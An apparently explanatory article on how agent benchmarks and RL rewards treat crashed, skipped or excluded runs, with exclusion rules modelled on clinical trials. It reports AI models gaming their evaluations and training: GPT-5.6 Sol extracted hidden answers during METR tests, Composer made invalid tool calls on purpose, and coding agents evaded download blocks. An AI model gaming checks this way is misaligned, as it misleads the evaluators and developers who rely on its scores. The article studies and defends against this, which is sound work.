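p(1 − m) ≤ pass rate over all planned runs ≤ p(1 − m) + m

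The lower bound is the score if every excluded run failed, and the upper bound is the score if every one passed. The gap between them always equals m, the share of planned runs excluded, so excluding 5% of runs leaves a range of 5 percentage points whether the evaluator planned 100 runs or 100,000.

The true rate depends on q, the share of excluded runs that would have passed:

published rate − rate over all planned runs = m(p − q)

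This is the clinical-trial bias formula from earlier, written for runs instead of patients. The published rate is too high if the excluded runs would have failed more often than the others, for instance because long, difficult runs strain the servers more and crash more often.

The change can be very large. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes a breakdown of why agents fail on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The breakdown covers only runs that ended in a pass, a wrong answer or a time-out by the agent. It leaves out the roughly 27% of runs that were spoiled by other infrastructure errors, such as lost connections, failed logins and crashed sandboxes.

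Suppose an agent passed 60% of its runs after a filter of that size, which leaves out 27% of runs. Its pass rate over all runs could be anywhere from 44% (0.6 × 0.73), if every excluded run failed, to 71%, if every one passed. The 60% is invented, and Buchanan and colleagues do not state whether their headline accuracies use the same filter, so this range isn't a correction to any Terminal-Bench score.

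The excluded runs are unlikely to be all passes or all failures. Buchanan and colleagues graded the work that agents had done when time ran out, and 11.8% of those runs passed. Counting every unfinished run as a failure would have missed those passes.

Evaluators can also fix the fault and rerun the task, which lets them measure q instead of guessing it. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks. The average pass rate on those 28 rose from about 35% to 48%. One programming task rose from 5% to 80% because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. A document-formatting task fell from 53.3% to 36.7% because a broken environment had left the grader without the right answer, and the grader had accepted wrong ones. Dropping the 28 tasks would have hidden both kinds of error.

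### Keeping unknown results as unknown

Exclusions create more uncertainty when an evaluator compares two agents or methods. In the worst case, every excluded run on one side would have passed and every excluded run on the other would have failed. The range for the difference is as wide as the two excluded shares added together. Suppose two agents score 60% and 50% on their remaining runs. If 5% of each agent's runs were excluded, the first agent is still ahead, by between 4.5 and 14.5 points. If 27% were excluded, either agent could be ahead.

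*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) publishes this kind of range. It tests whether advice helps an agent recover after one of its tools fails. Agents had to file an issue and write a report in GitLab, a system for managing software projects, while the test program injected errors such as a temporary refusal to accept changes. An agent that tried to stop too early received either specific advice or a neutral message offering another turn.

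Gupta planned 1,944 runs, and 1,883 finished. Infrastructure problems interrupted the other 61, and four of the finished runs had ambiguous results. Gupta kept all 65 as unknown outcomes, and neither dropped them nor counted them as failures. For each model, the main comparison paired 216 runs with advice and 216 with the neutral message:

| Model | Unknown, with advice | Unknown, neutral message | Effect of advice in complete pairs | Range over all planned pairs |
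|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | −8.33 points | −8.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 4 | 0.00 points | −3.24 to +1.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 | 16 | +1.06 points | −4.63 to +11.11 |

For GPT-4.1, 73 runs with advice and 67 runs with the neutral message are known to have passed. If all 18 unknown runs with advice failed and all 16 unknown neutral runs passed, the totals would be 73 and 83, and advice would lower the pass rate by 10/216, or 4.63 percentage points. In the opposite case, the totals would be 91 and 67, and advice would raise the pass rate by 11.11 points. The data therefore can't show whether advice helped or harmed GPT-4.1, although the complete pairs alone would suggest a small benefit.

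Overall, 3.3% of the planned runs had unknown outcomes, but GPT-4.1 accounted for 34 of the 44 in this comparison, or nearly 8% of its runs. A single total for the whole study would have hidden this, so evaluators should report exclusions separately for each model and condition, just as trials report them for each treatment group. GPT-4o mini had no missing results, so the conclusion that advice lowered its pass rate in these runs doesn't depend on any assumption about excluded cases.

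### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Most runs in the examples so far dropped out because something broke. A run can also finish but have a result that is hard to interpret because the agent cheated. METR faced this problem in June 2026, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected an unusually high rate of cheating.

METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, rather than reporting a pass rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Experts attempt each task, and METR usually takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. The model attempts more than a hundred tasks, six times each. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of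 two hours therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, however quickly the model finishes them.

For this evaluation, cheating meant exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task prohibited. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

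| Cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Closest clinical-trial strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Composite |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Treatment policy |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Hypothetical |

Counting cheating runs as failures gives the lower bound on a pass rate, and counting them as successes gives the upper bound. These bounds differ by at most the share of runs that cheated. The gap between time horizon estimates has no such limit, and here the higher estimate is at least 24 times the lower one.

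The choice also changes the model's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far ahead of both.

### What each estimate measures

The three calculations answer different questions, as the strategies for handling events during a trial do.

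METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure. This resembles a composite strategy, which would make the cheating part of the outcome, so that success means completing the task within the rules. The method works well for estimating how much honest work a user can expect. It works less well for estimating what the model is capable of, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, in which case the estimate would be too low.

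Counting cheating as success only loosely resembles a treatment policy strategy in clinical trials, which uses the recorded result whatever happened along the way. A patient who takes extra painkillers and reports less pain is in less pain, even if the trial drug didn't cause the relief. But a model that extracts the expected answer passes without doing the task, so the result measures how well the model can get a pass by any means, which isn't what METR wanted to know.

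A hypothetical strategy estimates what would have happened if the model had not cheated. Discarding the cheating runs does this properly only if there is a justified prediction for each discarded result. Here the prediction comes from the fitted curve, which in effect assumes that the cheating runs would otherwise have succeeded as often as honest runs on tasks of similar length. That is doubtful if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck. The remaining runs are then the ones that were going well, as in a per-protocol analysis, and the estimate is too high.

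None of the three resembles a while-on-treatment strategy, which would grade the agent's work as it stood just before the cheating. That grade could be informative when the agent has made real progress. In the *SpecBench* compiler task, for instance, Codex had written a real compiler before a table of stored answers replaced it. The strategy would be less useful for an agent that cheats at the start.

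### Why discarding runs lost the most useful tasks

Discarding the cheating attempts left METR without any data for several long tasks that were especially informative. An invented example shows why that matters so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of each of four lengths:

| Task length | Honest passes | Honest failures | Cheating attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 | 0 | 0 |
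| 4 hours | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 16 hours | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 64 hours | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rates are 100%, 90%, 40% and 0%, so the time horizon, the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, is between 4 and 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rates are 100%, 90%, 80% and 100%. These never fall to 50%, so finding a time horizon requires extending the curve far beyond the longest task.

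If the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, the success rates are 100%, 90% and 67%, with no rate at 64 hours because every attempt at that length was discarded. The data stop before the rate falls to 50%, so the time horizon could be 25 hours or several hundred, depending on how steeply the curve continues to fall. Results at 64 hours could have narrowed that range, but the one-hour tasks don't help because a model with either time horizon would pass nearly all of them.

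The evaluator in this example discarded 14 of 40 runs and lost almost all the evidence about the number being estimated. METR lost evidence in the same way, and its confidence interval runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. Evaluators who exclude runs should therefore report which tasks lost all their data, as well as the total number of exclusions.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Even when a model doesn't cheat, METR's tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, which rules out two of the three figures and most of the interval around the third. METR therefore relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research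 tasks.

Some of that evidence came from OpenAI, the company under evaluation, which also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. Publishing all three estimates was more useful than choosing one because it lets readers see that the answer depends mostly on a decision about scoring.

### Failed attempts by people

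The same problem affects METR's measurements of how long tasks take people. METR averages the times of experts who completed a task and leaves out those who failed. If two experts each finish a task in two hours and a third gives up after five, the task counts as two hours long, although a typical expert would probably need longer. Understating task lengths also understates the time horizon of any model that completes them.

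ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises models' time horizons by 28–47%. The time it takes for the horizon to double from one generation of models to the next changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. We would expect this if leaving out failed attempts shifts all the models' horizons in roughly the same way. But the reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled experts, in which case the bias would vary with task length and the doubling time could be wrong too.

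## What should an exclusion rule for agent runs say?

An evaluator who waits for the results before deciding how to treat broken runs can choose whichever treatment gives the better score, so the rule has to come first. Most of it follows from the conditions that make exclusions safe in a clinical trial:

| In a clinical trial | In an agent evaluation |
|---|---|
| List everyone assigned to a treatment | List every run before the first one starts |
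| Exclude only for facts that the treatment couldn't affect | Exclude only for faults that the agent couldn't cause |
| Check every patient equally closely | Look for the fault in runs that passed as well as runs that failed |
| Give the decision to someone who can't see treatments or outcomes | Hide the model's name and the grade |
| Report everyone assigned and every exclusion | Report the score over all listed runs, and every exclusion |

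The rule also needs a limit on retries because evaluators can restart a run from the beginning, which researchers in a clinical trial can't do with a patient's treatment.

### Evidence that the agent can't produce

A machine failure before the agent receives its task is the nearest equivalent to a fact that staff recorded before treatment. The agent may have caused any later failure. An error message from inside its sandbox is weak evidence that it didn't, because the agent could have printed "connection lost" itself.

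*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on repairing servers and databases and gave them full control of the machines. In one task, some agents fixed a mismatch in security keys but made another server unreachable. An evaluator who saw only the broken connection could easily have blamed the network.

Better evidence comes from outside the agent's machine. The cloud provider may have recorded an outage, or unrelated runs on other machines may have failed at the same time. Such records don't always settle the cause; for example, a log may show that a machine ran out of memory but not whose program used it. If the cause remains unclear, the run should count, because otherwise an agent could benefit from an unexplained crash.

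Faults can also produce false passes. Chen (2026) found one while testing agents on τ-bench, a well-known benchmark, and describes it in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*. The benchmark's grader worked out the right answer by running the reference solution in the agent's database, then left the database in that state. This didn't affect the benchmark's own program, which had already read the database. Chen's program scored each run afterwards, so it found the right answer already there. When Chen replayed the agents' actions on a clean database, the success rate over 4,320 runs fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents lost 24 to 34 points, and a different agent came first.

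Chen's checks for such faults include two simple ones any team can run beforehand: an agent that does nothing must fail, and the reference solution must pass.

### Three published rules and three incidents

*InfraBench* excludes an attempt only if the machine or the agent program fails to start, in which case the evaluators try again without recording a score. Once the agent has started, they grade every attempt, including those that time out or end abnormally. Attempts score zero if they are missing or if the agent leaves the machine too damaged to grade.

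*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) uses a different rule for its 555 customer-service and sales tasks. The score is the number of passes divided by the number of tasks with a valid grade. This excludes tasks where the infrastructure fails, or where the grading model breaks down or gives an invalid reply. Failures that the evaluators attribute to the agent, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, still count. A timeout counts as a failure once a person has confirmed that the agent wasn't converging on an answer. The evaluators also publish the share of tasks with a valid grade.

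The *ETA* rule keeps every launched run in the main denominator if the researchers promised to count them all. Under the rule, infrastructure failures include an unavailable service, a missing record and the wrong task loading. Running out of time in a working environment is an ordinary failure.

Suppose each team plans 100 runs of the same agent. It passes 60 and gives wrong answers in 25. Of the other 15, five stop partway because a server goes down, five run out of time before finishing the work, and five end when the agent fills the disk, so the grader can't start.

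| | *InfraBench* | *CRM-Agent-Bench* | *ETA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server outage partway | Graded as it stands, or zero | Leaves the denominator | Stays in, without a pass |
| Timeout | Graded as it stands | Failure, once a person confirms the cause | Failure |
| Crash the agent caused | Zero | Failure, if the evaluator identifies the cause | Stays in, without a pass |
| Main score | 60/100 = 60% | 60/95 = 63.2% | 60/100 = 60% |

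Under the *CRM-Agent-Bench* rule, the score depends on a correct diagnosis. If the evaluators mistook the five full disks for server trouble, the score would rise to 60/90, or 66.7%. The same mistake would leave the other two main scores unchanged, but those scores count an outage against the agent that it didn't cause. If the outage had come before the agent started, the *InfraBench* evaluators would have tried again, and about three of the five new attempts would probably have passed.

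The *InfraBench* rule also works when records are incomplete. Gao and colleagues have logs of the agents' actions for only 515 of 648 planned attempts, and for one model they have logs for only 1 of 36 attempts. A rule that required them to determine who caused each crash would have been hard to apply to that model.

### How the rules worked in practice

*CRM-Agent-Bench* tested 16 systems three times each, for a total of 26,640 planned runs. Only three runs lack a valid grade, but one of them affected a ranking. In the third round, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each passed 465 tasks. Opus had 554 valid grades and GPT-5.5 had 555, so Opus came second with 83.9% and GPT-5.5 third with 83.8%. If Opus had been graded on all 555 planned tasks, it would have tied with GPT-5.5 by failing the missing task or stayed ahead by passing it.

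Missing grades can also be more common for some systems than others. The benchmark reports a separate pass rate for the check on what the agent tells the customer, which applies to 402 tasks. Thirteen of the 16 systems have results for all 402, but Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which tied for the lowest overall score, is missing results for 10. Evaluators who have saved an agent's work can usually grade it again, so a broken grader is a poor reason to drop a run.

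A timeout can have more than one cause. Banerjee and colleagues describe an earlier run in which Grok 4.6 had to look up the status of an order. The agent asked for a PIN that the task didn't require, and the language model playing the customer invented one. The agent tried the PIN 18 times, and the system rejected it each time. Meanwhile, the agent also looked up the order and found that it had arrived, but it didn't tell the customer before time ran out. The simulated customer made a mistake, but the agent already had the answer, so it is fair to count the run as a failure.

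*ETA* had to apply its own rule to three of its 400 planned runs of an agent controlling a simulated robot. Those three have incomplete records because their connection to the simulator expired after about 30 minutes. The paper kept them in its main result, 56 successes in 400 runs (14.0%), and reported the rate without them, 56/397 (14.1%), only as a diagnostic. If all three had succeeded, the rate would have been 14.75%.

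Those three runs would probably have failed. They were in the set of longest tasks, where only one of the other 97 runs succeeded. Across the experiment, failed runs lasted 1,867 seconds on average and successful ones 1,045, so a fault that occurs late tends to affect runs that are going badly.

A looser rule could have changed the result much more. In 66 runs, the agent stopped to ask for help when nobody was there to give it. Someone could argue that these runs were unfair tests, and excluding them would raise the success rate to 56/334, or 16.8%. The researchers counted them as failures because the plan allowed no human help.

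*ETA*'s definition would need to be stricter for coding agents. It treats a missing record as an infrastructure failure, which is safe only if the agent can't delete the record. When researchers compare two versions of an agent on the same task, *ETA*'s protocol also invalidates both runs if a fault may have affected either. This keeps the comparison balanced, but it would hide a crash that one version caused.

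### Retries and blind decisions

Retrying failed runs can raise a score as much as excluding them. Suppose an agent passes 60 runs out of 100, and the evaluators find a technical excuse to repeat 10 of the 40 failures. If the agent passes 60% of the repeats too, its score rises to 66%. The total is still 100 runs, so readers can't tell from it that any were repeated. Evaluators should therefore publish every attempt, including those they replaced.

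Retrying until a run finishes is riskier still. If long runs break more often, the run that finishes is likely to be a short one, and short runs may succeed more or less often than long ones. A fixed limit on retries reduces this bias and prevents a team from retrying until it gets a result it likes.

A program can apply most of the rule without reading the grade. Some questions need a person, such as whether a slow server or the agent used up the time. Like the blinded adjudicators in a clinical trial, that person should work from records with the model's name and the result removed. A full transcript often reveals both, so it makes sense to start with the server logs and open the transcript only if the cause is still unclear.

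### What pre-registered agent studies did

*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* shows that even careful rules can exclude the wrong runs. Three models each reviewed and then fixed 465 code changes, for a total of 1,395 runs. The researchers repeated runs that hit infrastructure failures until they succeeded, so none were excluded for that reason. In all 28 excluded runs, a safeguard had stopped the agent while it was fixing the code, usually a sign that the agent was stuck.

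The researchers excluded these runs because an unfinished fix left no complete record. But the study measured how much text the agents processed, and these agents had processed plenty before the safeguard stopped them. The researchers gave the same reason for keeping reviews that a safeguard had stopped, so the two rules are hard to reconcile. Excluding the 28 runs probably changed the results little, since they are only 2% of the total.

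Dropping the stopped reviews strengthened the evidence that agents use less text on healthier code in the pilot, but weakened it in the main study, where only the Qwen model had stopped reviews. With those reviews included, each extra point of code quality on a ten-point scale went with 4.8% less text. Without them, the figure fell to 2.6%, and the confidence interval included zero. The affected code was less healthy and its reviews had used 2.6 times as much text, so dropping it removed many of the cases the hypothesis was about. The researchers could not have predicted this from the pilot. They had registered their choice and published both results.

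They also dealt well with a fault they found partway through. Some of the agents' tools could return enormous outputs, in one case 11.3 million characters. The researchers stopped the study, registered a correction and repeated all 67 code changes whose data came from the faulty tools. Only 28 of these showed oversized outputs, but repeating all of them meant that the choice of what to repeat didn't depend on which results looked wrong.

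In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) studied whether a language model used as a judge gives the same answer to the same request. They repeated 100 requests at least a day later and required 99 identical rankings, but only 78 matched. They kept the 22 changed rankings in the denominator and reported that the test had failed. They also disclosed the data they left out of every denominator, including abandoned sessions and batches with a faulty format. Readers can therefore ask whether the discarded batches had anything in common, which they couldn't do with only a total.

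Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, trained a small agent in a simulated office where tools sometimes failed, to test whether it helps to give all attempts at a task the same random faults. The paper discloses that Sakib finished a pilot before registering the plan, and it explains how the study reused the pilot. It also reports an amendment to the plan and departures from it. Readers need to know about the pilot because a plan written after one may already reflect its results.

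Both of Sakib's main tests missed their registered targets. With shared tool failures, the agent's final success rate was 5.1 points higher on average and higher in all three repetitions. Sakib reports this as a secondary result beside the missed target, though an unregistered paper could have presented it as the main finding.

### What time stamps and hashes prove

A time stamp from an independent registry proves that a document existed by a certain date, but not that the researchers had seen no data by then. The code-review researchers registered their plan on 20 August 2026 at 14:14, but their review agents had started the day before. One model had finished reviewing 241 code changes and another had finished 84. The researchers say they stored these figures without reading them, and readers have to take their word for it. There is better evidence that no run was complete when they filed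 the plan, because the fixing stage began about four hours later.

The filed plan also wrongly stated that the agents had not yet run on the sample. The time stamp shows when the researchers made that statement, but not whether it was true. They corrected it on 24 September, and the registry keeps every version, so readers can see both the mistake and the correction.

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the code. A team can therefore publish the hash of a private plan, reveal the plan later and show that it hasn't changed. But a team could also hash ten plans and reveal only the one that suits the results. A public registry makes this harder if outsiders can see every entry.

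Hashes also can't show that a set of results is complete. If someone deletes a run and then hashes the rest, every hash will match. Zhu and Zhang reduce this risk by writing a log entry both before and after each request, so a failed request still leaves a trace. Chen counts a file as verified only if it is present and its hash matches, so a missing file can't pass. Neither precaution replaces a published list of planned runs.

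A matching hash also doesn't show that a measurement is reliable. Zhu and Zhang repeated 100 requests, all identical to the originals character for character, but 22 of the rankings changed. When they later repeated requests within a single day, only about 80% of the rankings matched, so waiting a day didn't cause the changes.

### A model rule

The rule below uses the score over all planned runs as the main score, because evaluators can calculate it without knowing what caused each crash. But unreliable servers lower this score. Teams can make comparisons between models fairer by running them in random order, so that an outage is likely to affect them all. They can also report a second score to show how the agent does when the servers work.

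1. Before the first run, publish a list of every task, model and attempt, with the time limit and the rules below.
2. For the main score, divide the number of passes by the number of runs on the list. A run that can't be graded is not a pass.
3. If the machine fails before the agent receives its task, restart it up to twice. Record each restart.
4. When time runs out, stop the agent and grade the work it has done.
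5. After the agent receives its task, blame the infrastructure only if records beyond the agent's reach show a fault that it couldn't have caused. If the cause is unclear, blame the agent.
6. Repeat each run affected by such a fault once, including any that passed. Use the new results only in a second score. If a repeat also breaks, leave that run out of the second score and say so.
7. If the grader is at fault, repair it and grade every run again.
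8. Hide the model's name and the grade from whoever makes these decisions.
9. Publish every restart, repeat and exclusion for each model, with the evidence and the original result.
10. Date any change to these rules, and state which results the team had already seen.

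## How should a training reward treat skipped, missing and crashed cases?

Leaving failures out of a training reward changes the agent as well as the score. If skipping or crashing gets a higher reward than failing, the agent can learn to skip or crash without planning to.

### Dividing by the planned number of cases

Suppose an agent attempts 100 small tasks and its reward is the average result. It solves 90% of the 50 easy tasks and 20% of the 50 hard ones, so its honest average is 55%. It then starts to void 80% of the hard tasks, for example by skipping their tests, without knowing which of them it would have solved:

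| Tasks | Planned | Ran | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Hard | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 47 |

The average over the tasks that ran rises from 55% to 47/60, or 78%, while the average over the planned tasks falls to 47%. The two averages are related:

average over planned cases = share of cases that ran × average over cases that ran

Here, 60% × 78.3% = 47%. A reward based only on the 78.3% ignores the 40 missing tasks. This is the same selection bias that is a concern in clinical trials, except that the agent controls which tasks are counted.

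If the reward is the average over the tasks that ran, an agent gains by voiding any task that its chance of solving is below that average. Voiding every hard task would bring the average to 90%. With the planned denominator, voiding a hard task gives up a 20% chance of a pass and gains nothing. But an agent that is certain to fail a task loses nothing by voiding it, so the planned denominator doesn't always penalise skipping.

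All-or-nothing rewards also need to account for skipped tests. *Explore More, Drift Less* gives a run a reward of 1 only if the number of passes equals the number of tests for the task, so a skipped test rules out that reward just as a failed one does. If the rule instead gave 1 whenever the test runner reported no failures, an agent could earn the reward by skipping the tests it would fail.

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) applies a strict version of this rule in a benchmark where agents extend their own code through 5 to 15 steps. Each group of tests has a declared number of cases, and a step earns zero if fewer run, if the code doesn't build, or if grading takes too long. The rule is for grading, so the benchmark doesn't test how a model would respond to it in training.

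Counting cases can't reveal whether a test was falsely reported as passing. When Zeng and colleagues attacked their own graders, they planted a fake test component that reported every test as passing, and an early grader accepted it. They fixed this by making the grader load its own test runner first.

### Why masking can make a crash better than a failure

Many developers train agents with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, and the training program subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward to get that run's advantage. Training then makes the actions in a run more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Many versions also divide the advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, which changes its size but not its sign.

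Suppose that out of eight runs, two pass, three fail and three crash. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0. The advantages depend on what the developer does about the crashes:

| Treatment of crashes | Each pass | Each failure | Each crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask them and leave them out of the average | +0.60 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Mask them but count them as 0 in the average | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Count them as failures | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
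| Give them a reward of −0.2 | +0.83 | −0.18 | −0.38 |

In the first row, the average is 2/5, or 0.4, so each failure gets −0.4 and each crash gets 0. An agent about to fail does better by crashing. Counting crashes as failures lowers the average to 2/8, or 0.25, so each failure and each crash gets −0.25.

An outcome with an advantage of zero can still become more common, because making failures less likely leaves more probability for everything else. For a simple agent that can only pass, fail or crash, the first rule makes crashes more common whenever failures outnumber passes. Masking is therefore most dangerous on the tasks that are hardest for the agent.

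*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trained its coding model, Composer, on real users' sessions. The developers originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because it then never received a negative reward. The developers fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples. They don't report how often it happened, but the case shows that the incentive to get failures discarded can affect a commercial model.

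The same reasoning applies to runs in which a monitor catches the agent cheating. If developers mask those runs, a caught cheat gets 0, an honest failure gets −0.4 and an undetected cheat counts as a pass. When the agent is likely to fail, cheating then scores better than failing honestly, even if the monitor catches it. The penalty for caught cheating needs to be at least as large as the penalty for failing.

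Developers can also penalize a crash more than a failed test. *Explore More, Drift Less* trains a model to fix bugs and gives a run −0.2 if it crashes, times out or produces no usable code change, and 0 if its code fails the tests. This matters most when no run succeeds. If five runs fail the tests and three crash, scoring them all 0 would teach the agent nothing. With the penalty, subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small difference, so failures get about +0.77 and crashes about −1.29. The agent learns to submit code that the grader can test, though not necessarily better code.

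Partial credit can have a similar effect. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes partial rewards, including rewards for finding the right files. With these rewards, an honest attempt that makes some progress earns more than a crash, as long as a crash earns nothing.

### The cost of punishing real outages

If every crash counts as a failure, an outage can give correct work a negative advantage, and the model learns to avoid whatever it was doing at the time. KAT-Coder's early training runs often contained sandbox faults. In the worst cases, the agent received empty responses for about 40 more steps after a single fault. The developers first blamed their training algorithm for the collapses and spent considerable effort adjusting it. After they repaired the sandbox, training collapsed about a tenth as often.

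When outages count as failures and are equally likely in every run, they lower every approach's pass rate by the same proportion, so they mainly slow learning. But if longer runs are more likely to hit an outage, the reward can favor a worse approach. Suppose a server has a 10% chance of failing in any hour. Without outages, a careful approach that takes two hours would succeed 70% of the time, and a hasty one that takes 20 minutes would succeed 60% of the time. Counting outages as failures lowers the careful approach's success rate to 0.9² × 70%, or 56.7%, and the hasty one's to 57.9%. The agent then learns to hurry, even though the careful approach is better. It could also learn to avoid long tasks if it can choose its tasks.

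Developers therefore try to separate outages from crashes that the agent caused, as evaluators do. *Explore More, Drift Less* trains agents on everyday tasks in simulated apps and gives zero to a run that uses up its own memory allowance or times out because of the agent's infinite loop. If the server kills a run because another run on the same machine took too much memory, the training system drops the killed run before calculating the group's average, so that a false failure doesn't distort the other runs' advantages.

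The researchers describe this attribution as a rule of thumb. If the system attributes a crash to the server when the agent caused it, the group looks better than it should, and the opposite error gives the agent an undeserved zero. The researchers did not record how many runs they dropped, so they can't say how much the exclusions affected the result.

The researchers' experience shows how much reliable servers matter. Before they stabilised the system, similar training runs stalled at around 47% of tasks completed, and comparable methods later reached 73–74%. The researchers can't separate the effect of fewer false failures from that of fewer lost runs.

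Projects differ in which failed runs they exclude. *ClawGym II* (2026) leaves runs with explicit sandbox failures, such as a machine that doesn't start, out of both the average and the update. *PyVision-RL* (2026), which trains models to analyse images by writing Python, also removes runs that broke because the agent's own code was invalid or timed out. Removing these runs keeps training from crashing, but it creates the same incentive that Composer exploited. A developer could instead keep training stable by recording a zero for them.

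Developers can apply the same standard of evidence as evaluators, masking only confirmed outages and giving unexplained crashes a reward of zero. They should also log the masked runs for each task. If masked runs become more common over the course of training on tasks the agent usually fails, the agent may have found a way to trigger the mask.

### Runs that reach the length limit

Developers limit how much text a model can produce in one attempt. A model that reaches the limit may have been reasoning well but hasn't given an answer, so it's unclear whether the attempt should count as a failure.

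*DAPO* (2025), which introduced an influential training method, argues for masking. The default had been to penalise attempts that ran over the length limit, which could punish sound reasoning merely for being long. Masking those attempts made training much more stable and improved results on competition mathematics. *DAPO* also proposes a length-based penalty to discourage excessively long answers.

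The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reached a different conclusion a few months later. Its developers trained a mathematics model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At first, about 40% of attempts reached the limit. The developers compared three of the treatments in the table of advantages, applied to these cut-off attempts instead of crashes:

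| Treatment of cut-off attempts | Accuracy of finished attempts | Accuracy of all attempts | Share cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask them and leave them out of the average | Rose | Fell | Rose |
| Mask them but count them as 0 in the average | Fell sharply at first | Rose | Between the other two |
| Count them as failures | Fell sharply at first | Rose | Fell sharply |

Under the first treatment, as in the example with 100 tasks, the model got better at the questions it finished but finished fewer questions and solved fewer overall. Masking had removed the penalty for running out of space. The developers call this a form of reward hacking, though the model need not have intended it.

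Masking didn't help when the developers later raised the limit to about 32,000 tokens, where attempts rarely got cut off. All three models were equally accurate at that limit, and the one trained without masking used fewer tokens, so the developers left masking out of their final method.

These results don't show that masking is always harmful. The effect may depend on how many attempts reach the limit and whether longer answers are actually better. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) used partial masking for coding models. It masks a cut-off answer only if the answer isn't known to be wrong and the model hasn't started repeating itself, and it masks only a set proportion of the answers that qualify. This led to better final performance than masking all cut-off answers or none, and avoided the rapid decline that followed complete masking. But masking just 30% made answers grow about as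 quickly as masking all of them, so partial masking still encourages longer answers.

When a coding agent runs out of time or steps, developers can avoid this choice by grading the code as it stands, as in an evaluation.

### What training libraries do

Developers may not have chosen how their training program treats a missing reward, because a library often chooses for them. Masters and colleagues found several different treatments in the code they audited:

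| Library | Event | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiers | A reward function hits an error | Gives zero and includes it in the group's average |
| TRL | A reward function returns nothing | Records "not a number" and skips it when adding up the run's rewards |
| verl | A reward calculation times out | Gives zero in one of its reward systems |
| rllm | A run has no valid record | Drops the run without passing on a count |
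| ms-swift | A run is too long and the filter is on | Removes the run from the update |

Verifiers and TRL treat a missing reward differently but produce the same total, because skipping a value in a sum has the same effect as adding zero. If a run's only reward is missing, its total is zero in TRL's GRPO code too. The difference would matter if a library averaged a run's rewards, because skipping a value would then shrink the denominator.

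An error in a reward function is usually unrelated to the quality of the agent's work. If the grader breaks on three of eight runs and the library gives those runs a reward of zero, any correct code among them gets a negative advantage. The zeros also lower the average, which changes the advantages of the other five runs. Grading the saved work again avoids both problems. If that isn't possible, masking the failed runs is reasonable only when the agent couldn't have caused the error. An agent could cause one by, for example, writing output that the grader can't read.

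### Blocking and penalising shortcuts

An agent can still earn an undeserved reward in other ways even when the reward counts missing cases correctly. A developer can block a shortcut so that the agent has to continue honestly, or let the agent take it and then penalise the run.

When the Qwen Team trained Qwen3-Coder-Next, a coding model from early 2026, it blocked any command that contained both a link to a project and a word associated with downloading, and told the agent why. The team had already removed links to the online copy of each project, where an agent might find the published fix. But during later training, agents reconnected to GitHub or downloaded the project's history in other ways, as Rogero also recounts. The team didn't cut off the internet because that would have prevented legitimate work such as installing software.

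The team read through runs and concluded that the block had effectively eliminated reward hacking. With the block in place, the model also learned to work for longer, and its average number of turns per task grew from 50 to 130 during training. The block concerns looking up solutions, so it offers only indirect evidence about excluded tests. A similar rule could reject an edit that adds a skip marker to an existing test and let the agent continue, which, unlike masking, would leave it a chance to pass honestly.

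In *The Verification Horizon*, from June 2026, the Qwen Team tested penalties. A monitor searched each run's commands, edits and network use for known shortcuts, and the training program penalised the parts of a run that matched. The team regularly looked for new shortcuts and added them to the monitor. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, the results were:

| Share of runs | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
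|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
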